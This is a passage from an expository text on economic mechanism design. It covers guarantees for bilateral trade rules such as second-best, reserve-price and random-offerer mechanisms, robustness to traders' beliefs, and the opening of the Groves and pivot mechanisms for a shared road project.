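Pairs with a gap above 1/2 bring in money, and pairs with a smaller gap use it up. Smaller gaps cost more per unit of gain, so the designer should admit pairs from the largest gap down until the money runs out. Among all pairs with a gap of at least $c$, the average gap is $(1+2c)/3$, which falls to 1/2 at $c = 1/4$. The best rule trades exactly when the gap is at least 1/4, and it creates an average gain of 9/64 per pair, or 84% of the possible gains. The linear equilibrium with sealed offers produces the same trades, so no other protocol can beat it in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

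A fixed price of 1/2 also has an average gap of exactly 1/2, but it allows some trades with small gaps while blocking others with larger ones. For example, a seller at 0.49 can trade with a buyer at 0.51, but a seller at 0 can't trade with a buyer at 0.45.

Economists call efficient trade the first best, and the best rule that satisfies these constraints the second best. For well-behaved distributions, the second-best rule makes a sale when $(b - s) + \lambda[\psi_B(b) - \psi_S(s)] > 0$. The constant $\lambda$ measures how scarce money is, and equals 1/2 in the uniform example.

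### Half of the gains for every pair of distributions

The 84% share holds for uniform values. Liu and colleagues proved that the second-best rule secures at least half of the efficient gains for any two independent distributions, as long as the average gains are finite, so it never fails as badly as the best fixed price can. They also proved that no larger share holds for all distributions. Earlier work had placed the guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736.

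Their proof first drops the budget condition, so that a broker may run a deficit or a surplus, and counts each dollar of surplus as $\alpha$ dollars of gains from trade. Suppose that for every $\alpha$ there is a rule whose gains plus $\alpha$ times its surplus reach half of the efficient gains. Then, by linear programming duality, some rule without a deficit also reaches half, even if the rules for the separate values of $\alpha$ lose money.

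Next, Liu and colleagues round the values to whole numbers, smooth out irregularities in the seller's distribution, and show that the rule can be chosen without knowing the buyer's distribution. The target then splits into one inequality for each buyer value, which they satisfy in order from the lowest value up. For each buyer value, they start with the sales made at the previous one and add sales with the cheapest sellers until the inequality holds.

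In their example, $\alpha = 1$ and the seller's value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Because $\alpha = 1$, each sale's gain counts twice, once as a gain and once as money that the broker could collect. We then subtract what other types must receive to report honestly.

| Buyer's value | Target: half the efficient gains | Owed because of sales to lower buyers | Sales that meet the target |
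|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | Seller at 0, with probability 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.025 | Seller at 0, with probability 9/16 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.081 | Seller at 0, with probability 31/32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.178 | Seller at 0, always; seller at 1, with probability 11/32 |

A sale between the buyer at 2 and the seller at 0 creates a gain of 2, which counts double, and happens with probability $0.1 \times 9/16$. It therefore contributes $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 9/16 = 0.225$, which covers the target of 0.20 and the 0.025 owed.

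The third column shows how the procedure could fail. Each sale to a low buyer adds to the debt owed to every higher buyer, so the procedure might reach a buyer for whom no further sale helps. Liu and colleagues use most of the paper to prove by contradiction that this never happens. They take the shortest list of seller values that makes the procedure fail and show that deleting an entry leaves a shorter list that also fails. The number one half comes from the seller with the lowest value. In the hardest cases, the probability of trading with him that the procedure needs comes arbitrarily close to twice the target share. With a target of one half, this probability always stays below 1.

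A family of distributions shows that no one can guarantee more than half. In one simple case, the buyer's value is above $b$ with probability $\sqrt{c/(c+2b)}$ for every $b$ below 1, and is exactly 1 with probability $\sqrt{c/(c+2)}$. The seller's distribution is the mirror image, with the same probability at exactly 0. When $c$ is tiny, nearly all buyers have values close to 0 and nearly all sellers have values close to 1.

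In the budget condition, a sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1 brings in 1. A sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at $b$ below 1 uses up $b + c$, slightly more than the gain it creates, because buyers with higher values must then receive more. A sale with neither trader at the extreme uses up more than 2 and creates a gain of less than 1. The best rule therefore uses the money from sales with both traders at the extreme to fund sales with only one there, starting with the largest gaps between the traders' values. For tiny $c$, the money runs out when the gap falls to 1/4, and the rule achieves $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the efficient gains.

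Other members of the family lower the share towards one half. In the limit, almost all the efficient gains come from pairs in which the seller's value is 0 or the buyer's value is 1. But a large part of those gains comes from pairs whose values are very close together, and the money runs out when only about half the gains have been realized.

Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, get a better guarantee, about 0.725 whatever the seller's distribution, by assuming that the buyer's hazard rate never falls. This means that as the price she is known to accept rises, her chance of refusing a small further increase stays the same or grows. Uniform and exponential distributions have this property. If each trader has only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9.

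### When only the seller has a dominant strategy

A designer who does not want both traders to rely on averages can use a one-sided dominant-strategy mechanism, in which one trader has a dominant strategy and the other's strategy is best on average. Dobzinski and Shaulker show that every such mechanism amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer if it does not randomise and the buyer pays the seller directly.

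Suppose only the seller has a dominant strategy. As in the proof for fixed prices, the price he receives can then depend only on the buyer's report. In effect, the buyer picks a price from a list, and the seller accepts it if it is at least his value. If only the buyer has a dominant strategy, the seller picks the price.

The designer now chooses only the list of allowed prices. If the list contains every price, buyers with high values offer too little, because they will risk losing the house to get a low price. Dobzinski and Shaulker therefore set a reserve, a lowest permitted offer. The travel website Priceline did something similar when it let customers name their own price for hotels and flights and rejected bids below a hidden minimum. A higher reserve does more to raise the offers of the buyers above it, but it shuts out more buyers. For every pair of independent distributions, some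 reserve secures at least 0.746 of total welfare, whereas the best guarantee for a fixed price is 0.738.

In the uniform example the buyer's offer brings no improvement at all. Without a reserve, a buyer with value $b$ who offers $p$ expects $p(b-p)$, so she offers $b/2$. Sales to her then create

$$\int_0^{b/2}(b-s)\,ds = \tfrac{3}{8}b^2,$$

which averages 1/8 over all buyers. Now add a reserve $r$ of at most 1/2. Buyers between $r$ and $2r$ offer exactly $r$, and buyers above $2r$ still offer half their value. The first group contributes

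$$\int_r^{2r}\left(br - \tfrac{r^2}{2}\right)db = r^3,$$

and the second contributes $1/8 - r^3$. The total is 1/8 for every such reserve, the same as for the best fixed price. At $r = 1/2$ every buyer who can afford the reserve offers exactly 1/2, so the rule is that fixed price. A higher reserve is a worse fixed price.

The two comparisons disagree because a guarantee describes only the least favourable distributions, which are unlike the uniform one. Fixed prices do worst when a few buyers value the good enormously. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the buyer's value is 0.6 in 99 cases out of 100 and 100 in the other. The best fixed price is 1, which every seller accepts but only the rare buyer will pay. It collects 85% of the efficient gains. With a reserve just below 0.6, the ordinary buyer offers the reserve, and the rare buyer offers 1 because she won't risk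 losing so large a gain for a slightly lower price. This collects practically all the gains. In the uniform example, no buyer values the house that much more than the others do, and the benefit of letting buyers offer more than the reserve is offset by the loss from letting them offer less than a good fixed price.

Dobzinski and Shaulker prove the bound of 0.746 by relating the loss below the reserve to the loss above it. Among excluded buyers, the rule does worst with one whose value is just below the reserve. From the share of welfare it secures there, they derive a minimum share for every buyer above the reserve. A designer who knows only the seller's distribution can set the reserve so that these two shares are equal, which guarantees 0.71 of the welfare for every buyer value. If the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1, this reserve is about 0.64. A non-random fixed price chosen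 from the seller's distribution alone can guarantee no more than half of the welfare.

The step to 0.746 also uses the buyer's distribution. Dobzinski and Shaulker take 19 candidate reserves, bound the welfare from each in 20 ranges of buyer values, and solve a linear program to find the buyer distribution for which the best reserve yields the least welfare. More candidates should improve the bound. They also report that no deterministic Bayes-Nash rule can guarantee more than 0.89 of welfare.

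Which trader makes the offer matters. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2023) shows that letting the buyer make an offer, with no reserve price, guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum possible welfare, even when the two traders' values are correlated. With correlated values, no rule that gives only one trader a dominant strategy can guarantee more, and no rule that gives both traders one can guarantee any fixed positive share.

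A seller's offer has no such guarantee, even with independent values. Suppose the house is worth nothing to the seller, and the buyer's value is at least $v$ with probability $1/v$ for every $v$ from 1 to 1,000. Every price in that range earns the seller 1 on average, so asking 1,000 is as good for him as any other price. He then sells to one buyer in a thousand, and average welfare is 1, compared with about 7.9 if the house always sold. By contrast, when a seller rejects a buyer's offer, the house stays with someone who values it at more than the offer.

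### Tossing a coin for the right to make the offer

If the designer's goal is gains from trade rather than total welfare, the seller's offer in the last example achieves about 13% of the possible gains, and the buyer's offer without a reserve does badly in a mirror-image example. Each side's offer does well in many cases where the other's fails, so a simple remedy is to toss a coin to decide who makes the offer, and whoever receives it has a dominant strategy.

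This rule always collects at least half of what the second-best rule collects. Take any rule that does not lose money. Its gains are at most its gains plus its surplus, and by the budget condition that sum equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi_B(b) - s)\,\varphi(s,b)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(b - \psi_S(s))\,\varphi(s,b)\big].$$

The first term is at most the profit a seller can make by naming his price, and the second is at most the profit a buyer can make by naming hers. Total gains are at least as large as the profit of whoever makes the offer, so the gains under the two kinds of offer add up to at least those of the second-best rule. The coin toss yields half that sum on average, and therefore at least half the gains of the second-best rule. Together with the result of Liu and colleagues, this guarantees at least a quarter of the efficient gains.

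More direct arguments give better bounds. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) proved a share of $1/\pi$, or 0.318, and Xiaohui Bei, Wenhao Wu and Shengwei Zhou raised it to $1/e$, or 0.368, in September 2026.

Researchers have looked for distributions on which the coin toss does badly. In March 2026, *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reported an example, found by an AI-guided evolutionary search, in which the coin toss collects 48.2% of the efficient gains. By October, *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) had lowered the figure to 43.7%. The guarantee therefore lies between 36.8% and 43.7%, less than the one half that the second-best rule guarantees. In the uniform example, the coin toss yields 1/8, the same as an offer from either side.

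### What the traders have to believe

Bayes-Nash equilibria such as the linear one require both traders to know the distributions and to rely on each other to know them. A buyer who suspects that the seller has misjudged the buyers' values should change her bid. Dobzinski and Shaulker object that if even one participant is slightly mistaken, there may be no meaningful guarantee.

The designer can take this burden off the traders if the budget only has to balance on average. In the uniform example, suppose a broker sells the house whenever the gap is at least 1/4, charges the buyer $s + 1/4$ and pays the seller $b - 1/4$. Neither trader's report affects their own price, so honesty is dominant for both, and neither loses by taking part. The broker earns $1/2 - g$ on each sale. The average gap among these sales is 1/2, so she breaks even on average, and the traders share the full 9/64. Hagerty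 and Rogerson's theorem does not exclude this rule, because the theorem covers only rules that balance the budget for every pair of values.

But now the broker's beliefs have to be right. Suppose she assumes that both values are uniform between 0 and 1, when in fact sellers' values are uniform between 0 and 1/2 and buyers' between 1/2 and 1. The gaps are larger than she expects, and she loses 1/24 per pair, which is 25,000 dollars if 1 stands for 600,000. *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade* (Shi, Liu and Wan, 2026) points out that a rule that pays for itself under estimated distributions may run a deficit under the true ones, and addresses this by requiring a safety margin in the estimated budget. If values lie between 0 and 1, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the second-best gains takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ past observations from each side, so halving the error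 takes about four times as much data.

One-sided rules partly answer the objection. The seller needs no beliefs. The buyer needs beliefs about the seller's value, but not about his beliefs, and the two traders' beliefs need not agree. If the buyer is wrong, the harm is limited. A buyer with value 1 who mistakenly thinks that no seller's value exceeds 0.4 offers 0.4 instead of 0.5. Her expected profit falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, although the total gains fall from 0.375 to 0.32. A reserve of 1/2, which leaves average total gains unchanged in the uniform example, would have prevented the mistake.

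The designer's errors are also less harmful here. A badly chosen reserve prevents some worthwhile sales, but it cannot cause a deficit, because the buyer pays the seller directly. The buyer still has to judge how likely each offer is to succeed, and if she has no idea how sellers' values are distributed, she cannot work out from these rules what to offer.

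## The same sale when the traders' beliefs about each other are unreliable

A trader can rely on her Bayes-Nash strategy only if both sides have the right beliefs about each other. The economist Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theory took such beliefs too much for granted. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2004) quotes a passage in which he called for successive reductions in the "base of common knowledge" that useful analysis requires.

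### A rule that collapses after a small mistake

An auction described in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) is an extreme example of why Wilson worried. The seller uses side bets to make buyers reveal their values, a device that economists usually credit to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. The same bets would make the house sale fully efficient if the two values were correlated in the right way.

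Suppose that the seller's and the buyer's values are identical half of the time and independent the other half, and that neither trader knows which case has occurred. Each value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The house sells at the midpoint of the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher. Each trader also bets with a broker, winning 1 if the two reports are identical and losing 1 if they differ. If both traders are honest, each wins the bet half of the time and breaks even on average. If one lies while the other is honest, the liar's report has no real chance of matching, so she loses 1, which is more than she could gain from a better price. Honesty is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every worthwhile sale takes place, and the broker breaks even on average.

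Now let both traders believe that the values are identical 40% of the time instead of 50%. An honest trader then expects to lose 0.2 on the bet. Even the keenest buyer, with a value of 1, expects only 0.15 from the sale itself, and the same goes for the keenest seller. Both stay away, and a rule that should have realized all the gains from trade realizes none. (Carroll notes that the economists who studied such bets meant them as a comment on their models and never proposed using them.)

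### When working for all beliefs requires an ex-post equilibrium

A cautious designer might demand a rule that works whatever the traders believe about each other's values, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and Morris show in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) that this demand amounts to requiring an ex-post equilibrium in two cases. In the first, the designer accepts exactly one outcome for each combination of values. In the second, she cares only about who gets what and can set payments freely, including by adding or removing money.

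The first case has a short proof. Suppose the designer wants a particular outcome, including the payment, for each pair of values. The possible beliefs include those of a buyer with value 0.8 who is certain, and right, that the seller's value is 0.3. She could act like a buyer with value 0.6 who has the same belief, and get the outcome intended for 0.6 and 0.3. The rule works for these beliefs only if she doesn't prefer that outcome to her own, which is the ex-post inequality for a buyer at 0.8 facing a seller at 0.3. Since a trader could be certain of any value the other might have, all the other ex-post inequalities must hold too. With private values, a direct mechanism can then produce the same outcomes in dominant strategies.

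When the buyer's payment need not equal what the seller receives, the same reasoning applies to each trader separately. The payments that give the buyer a reason to be honest come from the case where the buyer is certain about the seller, and those for the seller come from the case where the seller is certain about the buyer. Because these are different situations, what the buyer pays may not equal what the seller receives. Bergemann and Morris find that the equivalence can fail when the budget has to balance.

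It can also fail when several outcomes are acceptable. Carroll retells an example of theirs with abstract outcomes, which a purchase makes more concrete. Nora and Omar are ordering a table from maker A, B or C. Only Omar knows whether he needs a small or a large one, and only Nora knows whether she is attached to maker C. Their payoffs are:

| | A, small | A, large | B, small | B, large | C, small | C, large |
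|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, attached to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nora, not attached | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar, needs small | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar, needs large | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants Omar to get the size he needs. She wants maker C if Nora is attached to it and otherwise doesn't mind whether they choose A or B.

No rule achieves this in dominant strategies. If Nora is not attached to C, she must get A when Omar asks for a small table and B when he asks for a large one, since otherwise she would do better by claiming to be attached to C. But then, if Omar needs a small table, he gets a payoff of 1 by saying so and 2 by asking for a large one.

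A simple protocol still works whatever the traders believe about each other. Nora names the maker, and then Omar names the size. Whichever maker she names, he does best to choose the size he needs. If Nora isn't attached to C, she names A when she thinks a small table is more likely and B when she thinks a large one is. In both cases, her choice is worth at least 1/2 to her on average. She may regret it once she learns Omar's type, so her strategy is not part of an ex-post equilibrium. This doesn't matter to the designer, who accepts either maker.

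This freedom does not make fully efficient trade possible in the house sale, because the designer's list of possible beliefs includes the independent, gap-free ones for which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved it impossible. But a designer who only wants large gains from trade has many acceptable outcomes, and she may give up more of those gains by insisting on dominant strategies than her uncertainty about beliefs requires.

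### The worst-case defence

Chung and Ely note a puzzle in the usual response to Wilson. A designer who doesn't know what people believe could ask them, so the less she knows, the more complicated her rules seem to need to be, yet dominant strategies make the rules simpler. Their 2007 defence of dominant strategies is that a designer who assumes the worst about people's beliefs gains nothing from asking about them.

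Chung and Ely study an auctioneer who wants as much revenue as possible. She knows how likely each combination of the bidders' values is, but nothing about the bidders' beliefs about each other. If honest bidding is a dominant strategy, her expected revenue is the same whatever they believe. Chung and Ely show that, under a condition on the values, there are beliefs for which no other auction earns more than the best auction with dominant strategies.

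In their example, the first bidder's value is 4 or 9 and the second's is 5 or 11, with these probabilities:

| | First bidder at 4 | First bidder at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Second bidder at 11 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second bidder at 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best auction with dominant strategies sells to the second bidder for 11 if his value is 11, sells to the first for 9 if the values are 9 and 5, and otherwise keeps the object. It earns 7.1 on average. The auctioneer could earn more by exploiting a difference between her beliefs and a bidder's. When the first bidder's value is 4, she thinks his rival is equally likely to have either value, but Chung and Ely suppose that he puts the chance of a high-value rival at only 40%.

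She could offer him a bet that pays him 1 if his rival's value is low and costs him 1.20 if it is high. He expects to gain 0.12, and she expects to gain 0.10 from him. But a first bidder whose value is 9 puts the chance of a high-value rival at 25%, so he likes the bet even more, and she expects to lose 0.45 to him. Since 60% of first bidders have the low value and 40% the high one, she would lose 0.12 on average.

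Under the worst-case beliefs, a bidder with value $v$ always believes what would be correct for an average bidder with value $v$ or more. So if a bet attracts him and would earn the auctioneer money when only he took it, it also attracts a bidder with the next higher value. In the example, the auctioneer's profit becomes a loss when that second bidder takes the bet too. Chung and Ely prove that no other use of the bidders' beliefs helps her either.

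Their condition, regularity, roughly requires that when the auctioneer sells to whichever bidder brings her the most revenue, no bidder loses the object because his value has risen. With two bidders who each have two possible values, it holds unless one bidder's low value exceeds the other's high value. Without regularity, the defence can fail. Chung and Ely give a distribution of values for which some auction with side bets raises more revenue than the best one with dominant strategies, whatever the auctioneer believes about the bidders' beliefs. Zhou (2025) extends the positive result from single-item auctions to other settings in which people can pay each other.

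### Predicting only that nobody makes a dominated offer

Chung and Ely's auctioneer may be unsure what bidders believe, but she still expects them to reach an equilibrium. A designer of the house sale might be unwilling to assume even that. At a minimum, she can assume that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse.

When traders make sealed offers and the price is halfway between them, assuming only that they avoid dominated offers predicts very little. A bid above the buyer's value is dominated, because bidding her value saves her from buying at a loss. A bid below her value is her only best reply to an equal ask, so nothing dominates it. The buyer may therefore bid anything from 0 up to her value, and the seller may ask anything from his value up to 1. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, they never trade,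 so the protocol does not guarantee any gains from trade.

At a fixed price, a buyer whose value is above the price can only lose by refusing to trade, and so can a seller whose value is below it. In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 therefore guarantees an average gain of 1/8 per pair, as long as the traders avoid dominated strategies. Yamashita (2014) asks which rule guarantees the largest gain under this assumption, in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*. In the version published in 2015, Yamashita proves that a fixed price gives the best guarantee for two traders with private values, under certain conditions on the distributions that the designer expects.

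This approach is closely related to requiring that a rule work under all beliefs. *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation* (Yamashita, 2014) shows that, with private values and under certain conditions, a rule works whenever people avoid dominated strategies if and only if it works in Bayes-Nash equilibrium for all beliefs.

Although the fixed price has the best guarantee, another rule may have the same guarantee and sometimes do better. *Robustly Ranking Mechanisms* (Börgers and Smith, 2012) compares rules on this basis and finds some for the two-person sale that rank above those with dominant strategies. It assumes only that each trader avoids dominated strategies and rules out none of the other's possible types.

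Letting the buyer make an offer, subject to a reserve price, does at least as well as a fixed price equal to the reserve, whatever she believes about the seller. With a reserve of 0.5, a buyer who values the house at 0.8 will offer between 0.5 and 0.8, so every seller who would have sold at a fixed price of 0.5 still sells. If she suspects that the seller wants more than 0.5, she may offer 0.6, and then sellers who value the house between 0.5 and 0.6 sell as well. Each extra sale is worthwhile because she never offers more than her value. If she sees no reason to offer more than 0.5, the result is the same as with the fixed price. The designer never has to know what she believes.

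According to Carroll, Börgers and Smith later applied the same idea to voting. A voting rule with dominant strategies essentially has to let a randomly chosen voter decide alone. Under their alternative, the voters may look for a compromise, but any of them can veto it and return to the random choice. No voter expects to do worse than under the random choice, and some expect to do better.

### Traders who expect the worst

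*Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (Wolitzky 2016) makes the traders cautious instead of the designer. Each trader knows the average of the other's possible values but little else, and judges each report he could make by his expected payoff under the worst distribution with that average. Wolitzky explains this uncertainty by supposing that both started with the same estimates, but neither knows how much the other has since learned about his own value. The traders assume the worst about each other's type but, like the robust-optimization bargainers in the hiring case, still expect each other to follow the equilibrium strategy.

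Pessimism of this kind can make trade fully efficient. Suppose both traders' values lie between 0 and 1, each averaging 1/2. The designer names a reference price of 1/2, and the traders trade at that price if both accept it. If one refuses but the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, they trade at the refusing trader's reported value. A seller at 0.6 and a buyer at 0.8 trade at 0.6, and a seller at 0.1 and a buyer at 0.4 trade at 0.4. Every worthwhile sale takes place and the budget balances.

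A buyer who values the house at 0.4 and believes in the uniform distribution would report 0.2, to get a better price from sellers with very low values. A worst-case buyer with the same value fears that the seller's value is exactly 1/2. No report below 1/2 would then get her the house, so she sees nothing to gain by lying. A worst-case buyer who values the house at 0.8 could report 0.3 to avoid paying 1/2, but in the worst case that report earns her nothing, while an honest report still earns her 0.1125 in expectation. The worst case for the honest report is a seller whose value is 0 with probability 3/8 and 0.8 with probability 5/8.

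The reference price works when the average buyer does not value the good more than the average seller. Wolitzky finds exactly when some rule achieves efficient trade. If the seller's average is $c$ and the buyer's is $v$, the condition is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\ln\frac{1}{c} \;+\; \frac{1-v}{v}\ln\frac{1}{1-v} \;\ge\; 1.$$

This result comes from a rule that gives each trader a share of the gains that depends only on that trader's own report. A buyer who reports a lower value gets a better price, but because the seller's average is fixed, she must also assume a greater chance of no sale. The rule sets her share so that the two effects cancel. If the seller's average is $c$, the buyer with the highest value needs a share of $1 - \frac{c}{1-c}\ln\frac1c$. The seller with the lowest value needs a corresponding share, and the two shares can't add up to more than 1. When both averages are 1/2, each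 of these traders needs 31%, so efficient trade is possible. When the seller's average is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.8, each needs 60%, so it is impossible. Traders who expect a deal are more tempted to bargain hard, so efficient trade is harder to achieve when it would bring larger gains.

The problem is interesting only if the traders' ignorance has some limit. Wolitzky cites earlier work by Luciano De Castro and Nicholas Yannelis, who put no limit on beliefs and found that efficient trade is always possible. Each trader is sure that there will be no deal and so has no reason to lie, an assumption that Wolitzky calls "rather extreme". Even the milder version, in which beliefs are limited, depends on real buyers and sellers being this pessimistic. If the buyer with value 0.4 believes the distribution is uniform, she reports 0.2, and some worthwhile sales fall through.

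### Traders who reason only a few steps ahead

Traders can also be wrong about how others will behave, even if they know how likely each value is. For example, a level-1 trader wrongly expects the other side to make random offers, and a level-2 trader wrongly expects to face a level-1 trader. In the uniform example with sealed offers, two level-1 traders realize half of the possible gains, and two level-2 traders realize more than 90%. The linear equilibrium yields 84%.

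Crawford compares sealed offers with the direct mechanism that has the same equilibrium outcomes. A level-1 buyer expects the seller's reports to be uniform between 0 and 1. When values are uniform, honest sellers' reports are too, so her naive belief happens to be right and honesty is best for her. The same holds at higher levels. The direct mechanism therefore gives traders of either level 84% of the gains, which is more than level-1 traders get with sealed offers and less than level-2 traders get. The revelation principle fails here because the two protocols give these traders different outcomes, even though they are equivalent for equilibrium players.

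When values are not uniformly distributed, a level-1 trader's beliefs are wrong even if everyone is honest. A designer who knows each trader's level of reasoning can adapt the rules to these errors. Crawford finds that Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that efficient trade is impossible then no longer applies, although the need to keep traders honest still limits what the designer can achieve. If the designer doesn't know the levels, and honesty must be best at every level, Crawford concludes that only fixed prices, possibly drawn at random, can be used. A single well-chosen price is then best. Robust mechanism design usually assumes that strategies should be dominant, but here that requirement arises because the designer doesn't know how the traders reason.

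Researchers disagree about whether more flexible rules can do better. Terri Kneeland lets traders report their reasoning level along with their value, and lets the outcome depend on both. She finds rules that make trade fully efficient in a setting close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano require a single outcome for each pair of values and equal treatment of all levels, and find that efficient trade remains impossible. As with Nora and Omar's table, a designer has more rules to choose from when she accepts several outcomes.

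### How far the impossibility reaches

*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that what de Clippel and colleagues found for one solution concept holds for a broad class of them. In Rubbini's setting, the designer wants one outcome for each combination of types, and every prediction that the solution concept allows must produce it. The results on the house sale required only that some equilibrium produce the outcome.

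The class contains every solution concept that meets one mild condition. For each type of each participant, the concept must allow at least one prediction under which that type doesn't gain by acting like another type. Different types may rely on different predictions, so participants' expectations need not agree with each other or with what happens.

The proof uses the fact that every allowed prediction leads to the same outcomes. In one of these predictions, a buyer with value 0.8 doesn't want to act like a buyer with value 0.6. So she doesn't want to report 0.6 in the direct mechanism that produces these outcomes, provided that the seller is honest. The same holds for every other type, so honest reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem then rules out efficient trade.

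The condition covers Bayes-Nash equilibrium, level-k reasoning as de Clippel and colleagues define it, and rationalizability, which requires each person to make a best reply to some reasonable guess about the others, even a wrong one. It excludes cursed equilibrium, in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others privately know, and naive Bayesian equilibrium, another model of people who misread each other. Under these last two concepts, a buyer may fail to notice that lying would be beneficial, so a designer can sometimes sustain outcomes that would fail if the buyer noticed.

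The theorem has two further limits. First, if the designer would accept any of several outcomes, the buyer may expect one and the seller another, and each can have a reason to be honest that would not persuade the other. Rubbini finds that the designer's goal then has to satisfy only a weaker, partial form of the honesty condition. Second, the designer still has to know what the traders believe about each other's types, because Rubbini relaxes only the assumption that people correctly predict each other's strategies.

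### The cost of finding out about the other side

When the best offer depends on the other trader, each trader has reason to learn about the other, and the time and money spent on this are a cost of the rule. Carroll (2019), in *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, counts such costs against the gains from trade. Traders may pay to investigate each other, to hide their own values or to prove them. Under a rule with dominant strategies, they have no reason to do any of this. Similarly, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez found Boston parents gathering information about other families' choices under a school assignment system in which honest rankings were not a dominant strategy.

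Carroll asks which rule guarantees the most welfare, net of these costs, whatever opportunities the traders have to gather, hide or reveal information. His answer covers sales in which each trader has two possible values, as in Myerson's example, where the object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer. Depending on the probabilities, the best rule is either one with dominant strategies or a flexible price, where one trader picks one of two prices and the other accepts or refuses.

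The seller can ask either $20 or $80. If only a tenth of buyers are eager, meaning they value the object at $100, an eager seller, who values it at $0, asks $20, because a sure $20 is better than a one-in-ten chance of $80. A reluctant seller asks $80, and all worthwhile sales take place. But if the eager seller knew that the buyer was eager too, he would ask $80 and earn $60 more. He would therefore pay up to $6 to find out beforehand, and an eager buyer would pay to keep the information from him. All this spending is wasted, because an eager buyer accepts either price.

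The waste is limited because nobody spends so much that he would have done better by spending nothing. An eager seller can always ask 20 and be sure to sell, and an eager buyer never has to pay more than 80, so each keeps at least 20 dollars. If a tenth of sellers and a tenth of buyers are eager, the flexible price therefore yields at least 4 dollars per pair out of a possible 4.60, while the best rule with dominant strategies yields 3.25. In this example the flexible price does better whenever fewer than a fifth of each side are eager, because most worthwhile sales are then between one eager and one reluctant trader, which dominant strategies restrict. If half of each side are eager, the rule with dominant strategies yields more, 31.25 dollars against at most 30.

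In Carroll's worst case, each trader has to pay to stop damaging information from coming out, rather than to investigate the other. The flexible price still works here because Carroll assumes that the traders understand the situation and play an equilibrium. If he also allowed them to be wrong about what their efforts will cost, a trader could expect to learn the other's value for free and end up paying a million dollars. No rule that rewards such efforts could then guarantee anything, and the designer would have to go back to dominant strategies.

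## A shared project paid for by the people who want it

In the house sale, everyone knows the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, but in a shared project, people don't know whether the others are for it or against it. Suppose Ruth and Sam live at the end of a gravel road and are deciding whether to pave it. They would split the cost equally, and each privately knows their net value, which is what the paved road is worth to them minus their half of the cost. Sam may dislike the faster traffic, so his net value can be negative. Each net value lies between −4 and 4, in thousands of dollars.

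Ruth's value for paving is $v_1$ and Sam's is $v_2$. Paving is efficient exactly when $v_1 + v_2 > 0$, and the best decision creates a total surplus of $S(v_1,v_2) = \max(0,\, v_1+v_2)$. If Ruth's value is 3 and Sam's is −2, they should pave for a surplus of 1, but Sam loses unless Ruth compensates him. Asking them for their values won't work, because each has a reason to exaggerate. If Ruth's value were 1, she would report 4 to outweigh Sam's −2, and Sam would want to report −4.

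### Paying each neighbour the other's value

Theodore Groves published a remedy in 1973. The designer picks the decision $d$ with the largest total reported value. Each participant then receives the value that the others report for that decision, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports:

$$p_i = \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(d) + h_i(r_{-i}).$$

Ruth values paving the road at 3 and Sam values it at −2, so they pave it. When every $h_i$ is zero, Ruth receives Sam's −2, so she pays 2 and has a net gain of 1. Sam receives Ruth's 3 and also has a net gain of 1.

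Honesty is a dominant strategy because participant $i$ ends up with $v_i(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d) + h_i(r_{-i})$. She can't influence the last term. The other terms add up to the total value of the decision, counting her true value and everyone else's reported values. If she is honest, the designer maximises this total, so no other report can leave her better off, whatever the others say. The subsidised house sale, in which the buyer pays the seller's report and the seller receives the buyer's, uses Groves payments with the $h_i$ terms set to zero.

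In the example, Sam receives 3 and Ruth pays only 2, so an outsider has to add 1. The designer can turn this deficit into a surplus by using the terms $h_i$ to also charge each neighbour the other's reported value whenever that value is positive. Each then pays only if their own report changes the decision, and the payment equals the other's loss from the change. Economists call this the pivot mechanism. Ruth pays 2 because her report of 3 changes the decision, and Sam pays nothing because his report of −2 doesn't.

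The pivot mechanism never needs outside money, but Ruth's payment has to leave the neighbourhood. If the designer gave it to Sam, he would report −2.9 to collect 2.9. If both values are uniformly distributed between −4 and 4, efficient decisions create an average of 1,333 dollars per pair, and the pivot mechanism collects 667 dollars of that in payments.

### Why no other payments work

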